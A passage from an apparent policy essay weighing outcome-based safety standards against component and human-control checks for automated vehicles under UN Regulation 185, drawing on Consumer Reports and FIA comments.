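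These are arguments against fixed tests, and regulators don't seem to have argued publicly against meaningful human control, but much of the same reasoning would apply to it. An outcome standard works whether a car has a driver, a remote operator or neither, and an authority can compare crash rates much more easily than it can assess an engineer's sense of responsibility. Avoiding crashes also matters a great deal to road users. If a car is much safer than a careful driver, it would be hard to justify keeping it off the road because the manufacturer's staff scored poorly on a questionnaire.

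Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, replied that the human benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. In comments on the draft global rule, it warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. This is mainly a problem in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA investigates after the vehicles are on the road. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority must review the safety case before the car goes on sale. Even so, the authority will need people who can find the weak points in a very long argument written by the manufacturer's engineers.

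The guidance meant to help authorities was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) went to a UN working party in September. Until it is final, two authorities could reasonably demand different evidence for the same claim. Authorities could therefore disagree under outcome-based rules too, though this is a smaller problem than with the cascade, because they would at least be judging documented evidence about the car's behaviour.

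Consumer Reports also wants crash reports to state whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether a relevant system had failed, whether the car had prompted a person to intervene or begun a safe stop, and whether anyone had assisted remotely. These details would help reconstruct the chain of control. Consumer Reports also asks for the distance driven with the automation on, because crash counts mean little without it. In its December 2024 survey of US adults, 59% strongly supported a component test, a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver would.

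The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, gives another reply in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It welcomes the requirement for clear guidance to users but points out that a car's technical ability to drive doesn't ensure that an ordinary driver can operate it safely. This objection matters most at level 3, where the outcome still depends partly on the person who takes over. It is weaker for a robotaxi, because passengers have no driving to do.

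Outcomes also arrive late. Serious crashes are rare, so a fleet may have to drive an enormous distance before its record is informative, and an update can make the earlier record a poor guide. Safety management is supposed to catch problems in advance, and a component-based assessment could help with this without becoming a separate approval test. The manufacturer would attach a component list to its safety case and name, for each component, one person who knows its limits and has the authority to delay a release. The approval authority would interview a few of these people and repeat the check after major updates.

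Such a list would cost little compared with the rest of the safety case, and it needs no scores. The main risk is that a company would name junior engineers who could take the blame but had no power to stop a release. An auditor could check for this by asking each person listed when they last delayed a release and what happened next.
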